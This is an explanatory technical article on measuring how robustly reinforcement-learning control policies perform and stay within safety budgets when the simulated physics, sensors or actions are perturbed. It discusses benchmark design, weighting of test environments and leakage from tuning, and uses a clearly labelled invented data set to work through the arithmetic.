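# Measuring the robustness of learned control policies across perturbed test environments

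## Policies, perturbed environments and the scores behind a result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control a system, such as a robot arm or a walking machine. Training usually takes place in simulation. It produces a policy, which is a function, in practice a neural network, that maps sensor measurements to actions. For example, a policy may map joint angles and speeds to motor torques. Many researchers train their policies in a single simulated environment, and a policy that works well there can fail when the physics changes slightly. To measure how much its performance drops, they run the policy in a set of altered copies of the environment, record the reward and the unsafe moments, and summarize the records in a few numbers that they use to compare training methods.

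Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, give the example of a factory that replaces a robot arm with one whose specifications do not quite match. The policy stays the same, but its commands now move a slightly different machine. They call the unaltered environment, which is usually the one used for training, the nominal environment. A perturbed environment is a copy of the nominal one with something changed, such as a mass, a length, the delay between command and movement, or the noise in a sensor. Researchers score the finished policies in the nominal environment and its perturbed copies, which together form the test family.

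### Return, cost and the safety budget

A simulation advances in short time steps. At each step the policy puts out an action, the simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function attaches a number to the outcome: close to 1, say, while a walking robot is upright and moving at the right speed, and close to 0 while it lies on the floor. One episode of a policy acting in one environment is a rollout. The sum of the rewards over a rollout of *H* steps is the return:

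*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H

The return differs from one rollout to the next because starting positions vary, sensors may be noisy, and many policies draw their actions from a probability distribution. The goal of training is therefore to maximize the expected return, E[*R*], which is the average over this randomness.

Training formulas often also discount future rewards, so a reward *n* steps ahead counts for only γⁿ times its value, with γ slightly below 1. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out that when the task itself has no discount, γ is internal to the algorithm, and they recommend measuring performance by the undiscounted sum of rewards.

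A high return does not rule out dangerous behaviour. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which in its simplest form is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. The cost of a whole rollout, *C*, is then the number of unsafe steps in it. Researchers fix a safety budget *B*, the largest expected cost they will accept, and the training problem becomes:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *B*

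*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) states the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit. A single cost is enough to show everything that matters for measurement.

The budget limits the average cost, so a policy with an expected cost of 95 satisfies a budget of 100 even if one rollout in three costs 130. The average also depends on the environment's physics, which determ, along with the policy's actions, what happens next. A policy can therefore stay within the budget in the nominal environment and exceed it in a perturbed one. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained policies that solved their tasks and met their cost limits in expectation, then changed the physics without changing the policies. In the examples they plot, for a cart with a pole, a two-legged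 walker and a four-legged robot, the return fell and the cost rose further above the limit as the changes grew.

### Why one algorithm yields many policies

In this field, "algorithm" means the training procedure, not the controller it produces. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat, and a trained controller to one rat in a maze. A biologist who wants to describe the subspecies tests many rats, because any one rat may be unusually fast.

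Policies from separate training runs can differ for two reasons. First, neural networks start from random weights, so two runs differ before any data has come in. Second, each run generates its own data. The policy's current behaviour determines which situations come up, and those situations shape the next update, which changes the behaviour. A small early difference can grow as this loop repeats.

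A program's random number generator starts from a number called the seed. The training seed fixes the random draws during training, and the evaluation seed fixes those during test rollouts, such as the starting positions. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) isolate the effect of the training seed in *GzDRL*, a framework for training robots in the simulator Gazebo. They trained a drone to hover, running the same algorithm five times with one training seed and five times with different seeds (1, 5, 25, 42 and 125), and held everything else fixed. The five same-seed runs gave identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each. The runs with different seeds had no checkpoint in common, and their final returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean. Every policy faced the same 20 test episodes, so the spread comes from training alone.

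This exact repeatability requires a deterministic simulator. The conventional link between Gazebo and a learning program passes messages with variable delays, and Haridevan and colleagues found in tests that trajectories from the same starting state diverged. Training twice with the same seed on such a system may produce different policies.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies with similar final returns may behave differently, and so differ in robustness and in how they fail. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a robotic peg-insertion task. Some training seeds produced policies that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. The manoeuvre worked in simulation, but it needed precise timing and was prone to failure on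 the real robot. A score from the nominal environment would not have revealed this weakness, which is a strong reason to test several policies per algorithm under altered conditions.

Hussing and colleagues model the policy as a random draw from a distribution that the algorithm defines. On this view, a claim about an algorithm is a claim about that distribution, and five training runs give a sample of five policies.

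A trained policy's score can vary even when the test conditions stay the same. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of four kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm, reports twelve pairs of test blocks, each pair run with the same trained network and the same ten placements. The same network scored differently when tested again. These policies learned from demonstrations, but policies that learn from rewards have the same problem, because a difference between two scores may come from the training seed or only from the rollouts. For SmolVLA, one of the four kinds, the training seed did make a difference, which was in whether the arm started moving at all. To tell the two sources apart, researchers have to count training runs and rollouts separately.

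### The array of raw scores

Suppose a group has trained several algorithms on several tasks, with several training seeds each, and has run every policy several times in every environment of the test family. Each rollout leaves two numbers, a return and a cost. Five indices identify it:

- *a*, the algorithm
- *t*, the task
- *e*, the environment, nominal or perturbed
- *s*, the training seed
- *k*, the rollout

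The raw result is a pair of arrays, *R*(*a*, *t*, *e*, *s*, *k*) and *C*(*a*, *t*, *e*, *s*, *k*).

Each combination of *a*, *t* and *s* identifies one policy, so seed 3 of one algorithm and seed 3 of another are different policies. All policies for a task are tested in the same environments, such as one with a short pole and one with a long pole. Each rollout belongs to one policy in one environment. Ten more rollouts improve the estimate for that policy, but they give no information about the next policy the algorithm would produce.

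Every number in a published comparison aggregates these arrays over one or more indices. Averaging over *k* estimates the expected return and expected cost of one policy in one environment, the two quantities in the constrained problem. A curve of return against pole length also averages over *s* but keeps *e*. A single overall score for an algorithm aggregates over every index except *a*.

Computing a result from raw scores can involve steps other than averaging, such as checking whether a cost is within budget, dividing a return by a baseline, or keeping only the score from the worst environment. When it does, the order of the steps matters. If one policy has a cost of 60 and another has a cost of 120, their average of 90 is within a budget of 100, but only half of the policies are. Two groups could therefore report different results from identical raw arrays without either making an arithmetic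 mistake.

An average score depends on how the test settings are weighted. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for robust algorithms, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) train policies with five seeds, freeze them and run 20 episodes per test condition. Their main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 altered settings. To get one score per algorithm, they average the settings within each kind of change, such as gravity, then the kinds of change within each task, and then the tasks with equal weight. In the online part of the benchmark, where algorithms learn by interacting with the simulator, a one-legged hopper has 24 altered settings and a reaching arm has 8, so a plain average over all settings would give the hopper three times the weight of the arm.

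### The design of Queeney and Benosman

The experiment in Queeney and Benosman's *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has all of these parts and is small enough to examine in detail. It used five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a public collection of simulated control problems with safety costs and adjustable physics. In Cartpole Swingup, a cart on a rail has to swing a pole upright. In the other four tasks, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each have to walk in one task and run in another. For each kind of machine, the researchers varied one physical quantity over a range centred on its nominal value.

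| Task | Source of cost | Altered quantity | Nominal value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | Cart outside a set stretch of the rail | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Walker Walk, Walker Run | Large joint velocities | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Quadruped Walk, Quadruped Run | Large joint angles | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0 or 1, so an episode's return is at most 1,000 and its cost is the number of unsafe steps. The cost budget is 100 in every task, or one unsafe step in ten on average.

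The budget of 100 applies to the undiscounted total cost. The paper defines the constrained problem with discounted sums and trains with γ = 0.99, but because the cost per step is at most 1, a discounted sum can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a budget of 100 would forbid nothing. The plots accordingly compare the budget with the total cost. Studies can state their limits in different units, which matters when comparing them. Mankowitz and colleagues, in the 2020 work on constraints, give their limit as an average per step, for example 0.115 in Cartpole, which comes to 115 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

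The suite's safety coefficient sets what counts as unsafe, and so how hard it is to stay within the budget. Lower values are stricter. Queeney and Benosman tried four values per task, from 0.15 to 0.30, and chose the strictest one at which a standard safe algorithm still earned the same total reward as one that ignores safety. In the two running tasks, they settled for the value with the smallest gap in reward. The budget is 100 in every task, but the definition of unsafe differs because the researchers adjusted it in each task to make the constraint difficult but not prohibitive.

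They trained each policy for 1 million steps, using five training seeds for every algorithm and task, and then ran ten rollouts of each policy in each test environment. Each algorithm therefore has 50 returns and 50 costs (5 seeds × 10 rollouts) for every test environment of every task.

The experiment compares four approaches that share the same basic policy update, so the differences between them come from how each one prepares for altered physics.

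- Standard safe reinforcement learning uses CRPO, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, which at each update raises the reward if the estimated cost is within the budget and otherwise lowers the cost.
- Risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), the new method in the paper, collects data only in the nominal environment but computes its training targets from five randomly altered versions of each observed transition, with more weight on the worse ones.
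- Domain randomisation trains across simulated environments with randomly drawn physical parameters, in one version the same parameter that the tests alter and in another version a different one.
- Adversarial training follows Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*: with a set probability, here 5%, an opposing policy takes over and chooses an action meant to drive up the cost.

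A second version of RAMU gives the five altered transitions equal weight. That makes six algorithms, each trained on five tasks with five seeds per task, for a total of 150 policies. Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also includes RAMU and domain randomisation, along with an adversarial method that disturbs the robot with external forces.

Mankowitz and colleagues used five training runs in both 2019 and 2020, as did Queeney and Benosman in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2026. The likely reason is computing time. Queeney and Benosman needed about a day on one graphics processor for each combination of algorithm and task, or about 30 days of processor time for the whole comparison. Ten more rollouts take 10,000 simulator steps, while training one more policy takes a million. A typical score array therefore includes few trained policies, even though their number matters most for a claim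 about an algorithm.

### An invented data set

The table below uses a small array of invented scores, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow than a published array would. The scores are for a single cartpole-style task, with episodes of 1,000 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and a safety budget of 100. The test family has three environments: a short pole, the nominal pole and a long pole. Algorithm A, the baseline, is a standard safe algorithm, and Algorithm B is a robust one.

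Each algorithm has four policies, trained with seeds 1 to 4, so A1 and B1 share a training seed. Each entry is an average over the rollouts of one policy in one environment, so it has no *t* or *k* index. Two algorithms, three environments and four seeds give 24 returns and 24 costs.

| Policy | Return, short pole | Return, nominal | Return, long pole | Cost, short pole | Cost, nominal | Cost, long pole |
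|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 700 | 900 | 300 | 80 | 90 | 130 |
| A2 | 600 | 880 | 100 | 120 | 95 | 180 |
| A3 | 760 | 920 | 260 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| A4 | 660 | 900 | 140 | 110 | 92 | 160 |
| B1 | 720 | 830 | 420 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| B2 | 640 | 810 | 280 | 85 | 80 | 115 |
| B3 | 760 | 850 | 380 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| B4 | 680 | 830 | 320 | 75 | 72 | 105 |

With the nominal pole, policy A2 earns 880 out of a possible 1,000 and spends 95 steps per episode in an unsafe state, just inside the budget. With the long pole, it earns 100 and is unsafe for 180 steps. The returns of the four A policies are within 40 points of each other in the nominal environment, but the best and worst are 200 points apart with the long pole.

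## Choosing the family of test environments

The three poles in the invented data set are one of many possible test families. Anyone building a real one has to decide what to change, how far to change it, how often to redraw the change during a test, and whether to make several changes at once. Every later score depends on these decisions, which differ between published benchmarks.

### What to change

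Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, sort perturbations by where they enter the loop between policy and environment: at the observation, at the action, or in the environment itself. Chen and colleagues use a finer division, and five of their categories can affect a finished policy:

- **Dynamics.** The same action in the same state has a different result, because a mass, a length, friction, gravity or motor strength has changed, or because something pushes the robot.
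- **Observations.** The robot is unaltered, but its sensors are noisy or have a constant offset.
- **Actions.** The motors carry out something other than the command, for example because of noise or poor calibration.
- **Delay.** Observations or commands arrive late. With an action delay of *d* steps, the robot executes at step *t* the command that the policy issued at step *t* − *d*.
- **Appearance and layout.** The lighting, the camera image or the position of the goal changes.

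Chen and colleagues' sixth category is the reward signal, which they corrupt during training rather than at test time, because a finished policy no longer learns and a corrupted reward cannot alter its actions. They then test the resulting policies in the nominal environment.

The most damaging type of change differs from task to task. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPiano*, trained simulated robot hands to play the piano and perturbed the observations, actions, reward, gravity, friction between fingertip and key, and starting position of the hands. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, changes to the actions and the starting position lowered the score most, while gravity and friction generally mattered less. Testing only gravity and friction would have missed these policies' main weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that changes in the dynamics did the most damage in two other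 tasks, a one-legged hopper and an arm that pushes an object.

A perturbation can also look harmless because of the score researchers choose to record. In a four-hand piano task, Xu and colleagues added a little noise to the sensor readings. The reward hardly changed, but the F1 score, which measures how accurately and completely the hands play the right keys, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15.

### How far, and how often

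Benchmarks have no common scale for the severity of a perturbation. OmniPiano's low, medium and high levels for gravity are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second squared, or roughly 5%, 10% and 15% of normal gravity. Chen and colleagues use four levels for their walking and hopping robots, from 10% to 40%. OmniPiano's high level therefore falls between their first and second.

Even within one benchmark, the same number can describe perturbations of different sizes. The medium level for action noise in OmniPiano is 0.10, which is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise, half the width of the range for uniform noise, and the shift itself for a constant shift. At this level, uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058 (0.10/√3) and never exceeds 0.10 in magnitude, while Gaussian noise exceeds 0.10 in about a third of draws. In their reward tests, Chen and colleagues widened the uniform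 range to ±0.866 so that its standard deviation would match the Gaussian version's 0.5. They made no such adjustment for observation noise, using a standard deviation of 0.10 in one setting and a range of ±0.10 in another.

How often the simulator redraws a perturbation matters as much as the perturbation's size. Suppose a sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the simulator redraws the error independently at every step, as with electrical noise, the errors largely cancel and their average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.01. If it draws the error once and holds it for the whole episode, as with a badly calibrated sensor, the average still has a standard deviation of 0.10.

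Some perturbations vary during an episode. Chen and colleagues keep the hopper's motors at 80% of their normal strength for the whole episode in one setting, and weaken them gradually to 80% over 1,000 steps in another. In a third, the strength cycles between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. The largest deviation is 20% in all three, but the gradual setting reaches it only at the end, so a hopper that falls early is never tested at the full 20%.

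### Four ways to build the family

**A sweep of one parameter** varies that parameter and holds the others fixed. Queeney and Benosman's test ranges, listed in the previous section, are sweeps of this kind, extending 25% either way for pole length, 50% for torso density and 67% for torso length. A sweep takes little compute, and its curve of return or cost against a physical quantity shows where a policy starts to fail. It doesn't test combinations, such as a long pole on a cart with extra friction.

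**A full product grid.** *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides sets of up to three parameters to vary in simulated robots. Its software takes evenly spaced values from each parameter's range and builds an environment for every combination. With ten values per parameter, one parameter gives 10 environments, two give 100 and three give 1,000.

The computation required grows just as fast. Zouitine and colleagues trained ten policies per algorithm and ran five episodes of each policy in every environment. A grid of 1,000 environments would therefore require 50,000 rollouts for one algorithm on one task. If each rollout lasts 1,000 steps, the tests need 50 million simulator steps, as many as were used to train all ten policies.

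A product grid also gives more weight to extreme cases as parameters are added. In a sweep of one parameter over ten values, two of the values (20%) are at the ends of the range. In a grid of three such parameters, 49% of environments (1 − 0.8³) have at least one parameter at an end.

The test ranges need not be centred on the nominal robot. The four-legged robot in RRLS has a nominal torso mass of 0.33 and a test range from 0.1 to 3.0, so nine of ten evenly spaced values are heavier than nominal. The same is true of the two legs that the three-parameter set alters. In 729 of the 1,000 combinations, the torso and both legs are heavier than nominal, and the left leg has at least eight times its nominal mass. The hopper's nominal torso mass of 3.53 is above its test range of 0.1 to 3.0, so every environment in its two- and three-parameter grids has a lighter torso than the nominal robot.

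**Random draws.** A designer can instead choose a probability distribution over the parameters and draw a fixed number of environments from it. The number of environments needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If a policy would stay within the safety budget in 80% of environments drawn from this distribution, testing it in 100 of them estimates that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

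Random draws can miss rare failures. If 2% of environments make a policy fail, the chance that 100 draws include none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The distribution matters too. For a mass between half and double its nominal value, uniform sampling puts one third of the draws below nominal. Log-uniform sampling, which treats halving and doubling as equally large changes, puts half below nominal. All policies should be tested on the same draws, which a fixed seed ensures.

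The fourth design replaces the fixed list with an adversary that searches for bad cases. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a program alters the sensor readings within a small limit to change the policy's output as much as possible. Gu and colleagues also implement an adversary that uses a large language model, which receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on.

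An adversarial search can find failures that a grid or a random sample would miss, but the result depends on how good the search is. A policy may score well because it is robust or because the search missed its failures. The search also adapts to each policy, so different policies are tested in different environments.

Zouitine and colleagues trained two algorithms together with adversaries and then ran each policy against its own adversary. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, one algorithm scored about −74 against an adversary that pushed the robot with external forces. The other scored about 10,990 against an adversary that mixed its own commands into the policy's. Zouitine and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank the algorithms, because they had trained against different sets of disturbances.

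### The grid of RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, RobustRLlib, combines several of these designs. It describes each perturbation with seven fields. The source is the part of the control loop it affects, such as the dynamics, and the factor is the quantity that changes, such as gravity. The mode is how that quantity changes: to a set value, by a random draw, by an adversary, over time, or by a combination of these. The magnitude is the size of the change. The resampling rule and an optional schedule determine how the change develops during an episode, and the seed makes random draws repeatable.

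For example, a gravity test has the source "dynamics", the factor "gravity", a set value as its mode, a magnitude of 0.8 times nominal, and no redrawing. Another group can rebuild the environment from all seven fields. The description "gravity reduced by 20%" wouldn't specify whether the change lasts for the whole episode.

The benchmark has 273 settings in three groups. The largest has 220 settings that each change one factor, grouped into four severity levels. The table shows some of these settings, with × meaning a multiple of the nominal value.

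| Task and factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | 10% up or down | 20% up or down | 30% up or down | 40% up or down |
| Reaching arm, motor gear | ×0.4 | ×0.2 | ×0.1 | ×2 |
| Racing car, surface friction | ×0.9, ×1.1 | ×1.2 | ×0.8 | ×0.6, ×0.7 |
| U-shaped maze, dry friction | 10 N | 20 N | 30 N | 40 N |
| Open maze, dry friction | 30 N | 45 N | 60 N | 75 N |

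The levels are specific to each task and factor. A friction force of 30 newtons is level 3 in the U-shaped maze and level 1 in the open one. For the racing car, 20% more friction is level 2 and 20% less is level 3. The reaching arm loses 60% of its motor gearing at level 1. In the mazes, one factor consists of four attacks on the actions, such as opposing or rotating them, and these have no numerical distance from nominal. An average score for "level 4" therefore combines changes of very different kinds and sizes, so comparisons between levels are easiest to interpret within a single row.

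The group of 220 settings is also less varied than its size suggests. Of these, 212 alter the physics or the motors, and the other 8 are the attacks on actions in the mazes. None adds sensor noise or delay. Three simulated robots (the hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker) account for 144 of the 220.

The second group fills this gap for the hopper. It has 22 entries. Chen and colleagues use each entry twice, once for algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator and once for algorithms that learn from stored data, for a total of 44. Observations, actions, dynamics and delay have five entries each, and the other two concern the reward during training. The dynamics entries include a push of 60 newtons on the torso for 12 steps in every 250. The longest observation delays are between 8 and 16 milliseconds, or one to two control steps.

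The best algorithm depended on the source of the perturbation. Among algorithms that learn by interaction, a version of domain randomisation did best under altered dynamics and delayed actions, while an algorithm trained against false sensor readings did best under altered observations and actions. An overall ranking therefore depends on how many settings of each type the family contains.

The remaining nine settings belong to tests that change several things at once. For the hopper, Chen and colleagues adapted ranges from a system for controlling humanoid robots. They vary friction, mass and motor strength, push the torso, add noise to the motor commands, and delay those commands by one or two steps. For the pushing arm, they adapted an earlier study of domain randomisation and also moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

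They tested their strongest algorithm of each kind under each change separately and under all of them combined. Both algorithms scored lowest under the combination, at less than half of their nominal score. Single changes also lowered scores substantially. Delay alone cut the hopper's score by about two thirds, because a late command can make a balancing robot fall. Testing only single changes can therefore overstate how well a policy would cope with a robot that is heavier, slower to respond and noisier at once.

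OmniPiano's robustness track has 216 settings, and it too allows combined perturbations. Xu and colleagues added perturbations one after another to a three-hand version of *Für Elise*, in the order observation, reward, action, gravity and hand position. Performance declined as they added more. Because they used only one order, a drop after the gravity change may come from that change alone or from its interaction with the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested each perturbation separately as well as in combination, which makes the result easier to interpret.

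Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark of Gu and colleagues, has over 60 tasks and lets researchers choose the type of perturbation, its mode, and whether it acts at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. This makes it easy to fit a test to an application. However, two groups can report Robust-Gymnasium results from different test families, so their scores are comparable only if the settings match.

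### Equal weights are a claim about deployment

Most studies average over their test family with equal weights. The general form of such an average is

score = *w*₁*R̄*₁ + *w*₂*R̄*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R̄*ₙ

where *R̄*ₑ is an algorithm's average return in environment *e* and the weights add up to 1. If the score is supposed to predict performance in use, each weight is the probability of meeting that environment. Equal weights then amount to a claim that all environments in the family are equally likely and that no others occur. Few designers would defend this claim if they had to state it openly, but the average relies on it all the same.

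The invented data show how much can depend on it. The average returns of the four policies of each algorithm are:

| Algorithm | Short pole | Nominal pole | Long pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 680 | 900 | 200 |
| B | 700 | 830 | 350 |

With equal weights, Algorithm A scores 593 and Algorithm B scores 627, so B looks better. Let *p* be the probability of the nominal pole, and let the short and long poles share the rest equally. A's expected return is 900*p* + 440(1 − *p*), and B's is 830*p* + 525(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 85/155, or about 0.55, so A has the higher expected return if more than about 55% of the machines in use have the nominal pole. Equal weighting sets *p* to one third without any evidence about the machines.

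Equal weights can be reasonable when a designer has no information about deployment, or wants to know how a policy behaves across a range instead of predicting its average performance. An evenly spaced sweep serves the second purpose well if readers see the whole curve, but not if a single average replaces it.

The width of the range similarly affects safety results. Here, a case is one policy in one environment, and it is satisfactory if the average cost is within the budget of 100. The policies and their costs stay the same in every row below, and only the test family grows. The last row adds a hypothetical extra-long pole with which all eight policies exceed the budget.

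| Test family | Satisfaction rate, A | Satisfaction rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal pole only | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Short and nominal | 6/8 = 75% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Short, nominal and long | 7/12 = 58% | 10/12 = 83% |
| All three and extra-long | 7/16 = 44% | 10/16 = 63% |

A's satisfaction rate falls from 100% to 44% even though no policy has changed. A rate of 80% therefore means little unless the range of test environments used is also reported, and rates from studies with different ranges are not comparable.

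Suppose a policy stays within the budget as long as the pole length is within a distance *d* of nominal, and a sweep tests many evenly spaced lengths up to a distance *w* on either side of nominal, where *w* is at least *d*. The satisfaction rate is then about *d*/*w*. A policy with *d* = 0.10 gets 100% on a range from 0.90 to 1.10, 40% on a range from 0.75 to 1.25, and 20% on a range from 0.50 to 1.50.

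The range also affects the difference between two policies. A second policy with *d* = 0.20 gets 100%, 80% and 40% on the same three ranges, so its lead is 0, 40 and 20 percentage points. The lead is largest, at 50 points, when the range ends where the better policy begins to fail. A researcher who picks the range after seeing the results can therefore make a new method look much better or only slightly better. Fixing the range beforehand prevents this, but the range may still be unrealistic.

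### Tying severity to measurements

One remedy is to measure the real system and place the severity levels around the measured values. Chen and colleagues did this for part of their benchmark. They tested a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The task was to insert a battery into a computer mouse using two robot arms. They varied eight factors, each with its own severity levels.

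Logs from the physical robot showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both values fall on level 2, so level 1 is milder than the real machine, and levels 3 and 4 are worse than anything in the logs. A policy that fails at level 2 has failed under conditions that already exist on the robot, while a failure only at level 4 matters if the hardware deteriorates or someone uses the policy on a worse machine.

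Measuring how each change affects performance is especially useful because the apparent size of a change can be misleading. In the same tests, the strongest image blur changed the camera image by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third of its nominal level. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Under the strongest change in gravity, the policy kept 95% of its performance.

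Designers who lack measurements often borrow ranges from earlier work, and these ranges can differ widely. In the combined tests of Chen and colleagues, the masses of the hopper's parts vary from 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal, while those of the pushing arm's parts vary from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, a roughly thousandfold range. Both ranges come from published robotics research, but a range that suited one robot and purpose may not describe the conditions another robot will meet.

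Logs from one robot can show that a delay of 83 milliseconds occurs, but not how often other delays occur on other machines, on other days or after a year of wear. Justifying how much to weight each environment would require measurements from many machines, or repeated measurements over time. Few groups have such data when they design a benchmark. They can still publish the score for every environment along with the average, so that anyone who later measures the real conditions can change the weights without rerunning the policies.

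## Keeping training and tuning separate from the test environments

A policy's score under altered physics is evidence of how it handles unfamiliar conditions only if those conditions were unfamiliar. Test information can leak if researchers train on some of the test environments, use test scores to choose an algorithm's settings, or adjust the task after seeing how one algorithm does on it. This can happen without bad faith, and it doesn't always favour the new method.

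Queeney and Benosman made four choices that show how it happens. A companion paper, *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023), gives some of the reasons. It uses the same tasks and test ranges and adds a method called OTP, which collects data in the nominal environment and then uses a small neural network to alter the recorded transitions in the way that hurts the policy most.

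### Training on part of the test range

Domain randomisation requires researchers to choose a range of physical parameters for training. Queeney and Benosman trained one version on the middle half of the test range and another by varying a parameter that they did not vary in the tests.

| Machine | Test range | Training range, first version | Training range, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Pole length, 0.75 to 1.25 | Pole length, 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
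| Walker | Torso length, 0.10 to 0.50 | Torso length, 0.20 to 0.40 | Contact friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Quadruped | Torso density, 500 to 1,500 | Torso density, 750 to 1,250 | Contact friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

The method turned out to depend heavily on knowing the disturbance in advance. The first version earned 14% more reward than the standard safe algorithm, the highest figure in the study, and had 28% less cost. The second earned 2% more reward and had 2% more cost.

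The first version has an advantage over every method trained only in the nominal environment. The second may understate what domain randomisation can do for an engineer who knows, say, that pole lengths vary but not by how much. It also covers only one alternative parameter per machine, and another might have worked better.

An average over the whole test range combines the half the first version trained on with the half it didn't. Queeney and colleagues report that in the two running tasks, this version didn't reliably stay within the safety budget in environments outside its training range. Scoring the two halves separately would show this directly and need no extra rollouts.

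### Choosing how robust to be

RAMU, the new method in the first paper, never trains on the test parameters, but it has a strength setting, ε. When the robot moves from state *s* to state *s*′, RAMU computes altered outcomes

*s* + (*s*′ − *s*)(1 + *x*)

where *x* is drawn at random between −2ε and 2ε for each coordinate of the state. With ε = 0.10, the altered movements differ from the observed one by 10% on average and by at most 20%.

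Queeney and Benosman tried values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in the two running tasks and plotted reward and cost over the perturbed test environments. Larger values kept the policies within the budget more reliably but lowered their reward. They chose 0.10 because it gave strong safety without a meaningful loss of reward.

This favours RAMU, since the standard algorithm has no such setting to fit to the tests. The advantage is probably modest, because a single value, picked from only four, was used in all five tasks. The published sweep leaves out three of the tasks, so the results on those three are somewhat cleaner evidence.

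The invented data set shows what such a choice can do. Suppose Algorithm B has three strengths, and the B policies in the earlier tables used the medium one. The averages over four policies are:

| Strength | Return: short, nominal, long | Cost: short, nominal, long |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 710, 860, 270 | 82, 80, 121 |
| Medium | 700, 830, 350 | 68, 72, 98 |
| Strong | 640, 760, 360 | 50, 55, 78 |

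The designers choose the strength with the highest average return, considering only those whose average cost is at most 100 in every environment they look at. If they look at all three poles, they choose medium and report a long-pole cost of 98. If they keep the long pole for the final test, they choose weak and report a long-pole cost of 121. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but only the second cost measures how it handles a pole that its designers hadn't planned for.

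OTP has a similar strength setting, which Queeney and colleagues set to 0.02, meaning changes of 2% on average. They report no sweep, so a reader can't judge whether test results influenced the value. RAMU's published sweep is more informative, even though it reveals a leak.

### Setting the difficulty of the constraint

The third choice, how strict to make each safety constraint, is part of the task itself. Queeney and Benosman based it on how much the constraint reduced the standard safe algorithm's reward. They used rewards from training, so they learned nothing about the perturbed environments from the comparison.

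It still affects the results in two directions. The baseline gives up little or no reward for safety in the nominal environment, so its reward is hard to beat there. But a strict definition of "unsafe" probably leaves the baseline close to the budget, so a small change in the physics can push it over, which gives a robust method more room to look better.

In the invented data, Algorithm A stays within the budget in 7 of 12 cases and B in 10. If a looser definition cut every cost by 30%, A would stay within the budget in 10 cases and B in all 12, so B's lead would shrink from three cases to two.

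Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to widen the range of candidate values when the best one lies at its edge. Quadruped Walk ended at 0.15, the strictest value tested, so an even stricter one might also have worked without reducing reward. Both running tasks ended at 0.30, the most lenient value tested, with a gap in reward that a more lenient one might have closed.

### How often the adversary acts

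Adversarial training also has a strength setting, the probability that the adversary takes over an action. Queeney and colleagues first used 10%, the default of Tessler and colleagues. The resulting policies were very safe but earned 5% less reward than the standard safe algorithm, which no other robust method fell below. To improve the reward, they then lowered the probability to 5%. The reward rose to 5% above the standard algorithm's, but the cost also rose, from 0.28 to 0.48 times the standard algorithm's.

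The RAMU paper includes only the 5% version. Compared with that version, RAMU has about the same cost (0.51) and slightly more reward (1.08), which looks like a small overall advantage. Compared with the 10% version, RAMU has much more reward but nearly twice the cost, so which is better depends on how much a user values safety. The companion paper reports both versions, so readers can see that the lower probability increases the adversarial method's reward but makes it less safe.

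### Unequal access to simulators and adversaries

Alongside the scores, both papers list whether each method needs a simulator or an adversary while it collects training data. Domain randomisation needs an adjustable simulator, and adversarial training needs an adversary that interferes with the robot. RAMU, OTP and the standard algorithm need neither.

Keeping training and tuning separate from the test environments matters in practice because some machines have no accurate simulator. Training then has to use the real machine, and nobody can lengthen its torso between episodes. An adversary that tries to cause unsafe behaviour could also damage it. In the quadruped tasks, Queeney and colleagues found that adversarial training produced policies with almost no safety cost at test time but had the highest safety cost of any method during training. A user who can't accept that safety cost during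 training can't use the method, even if its test scores are good.

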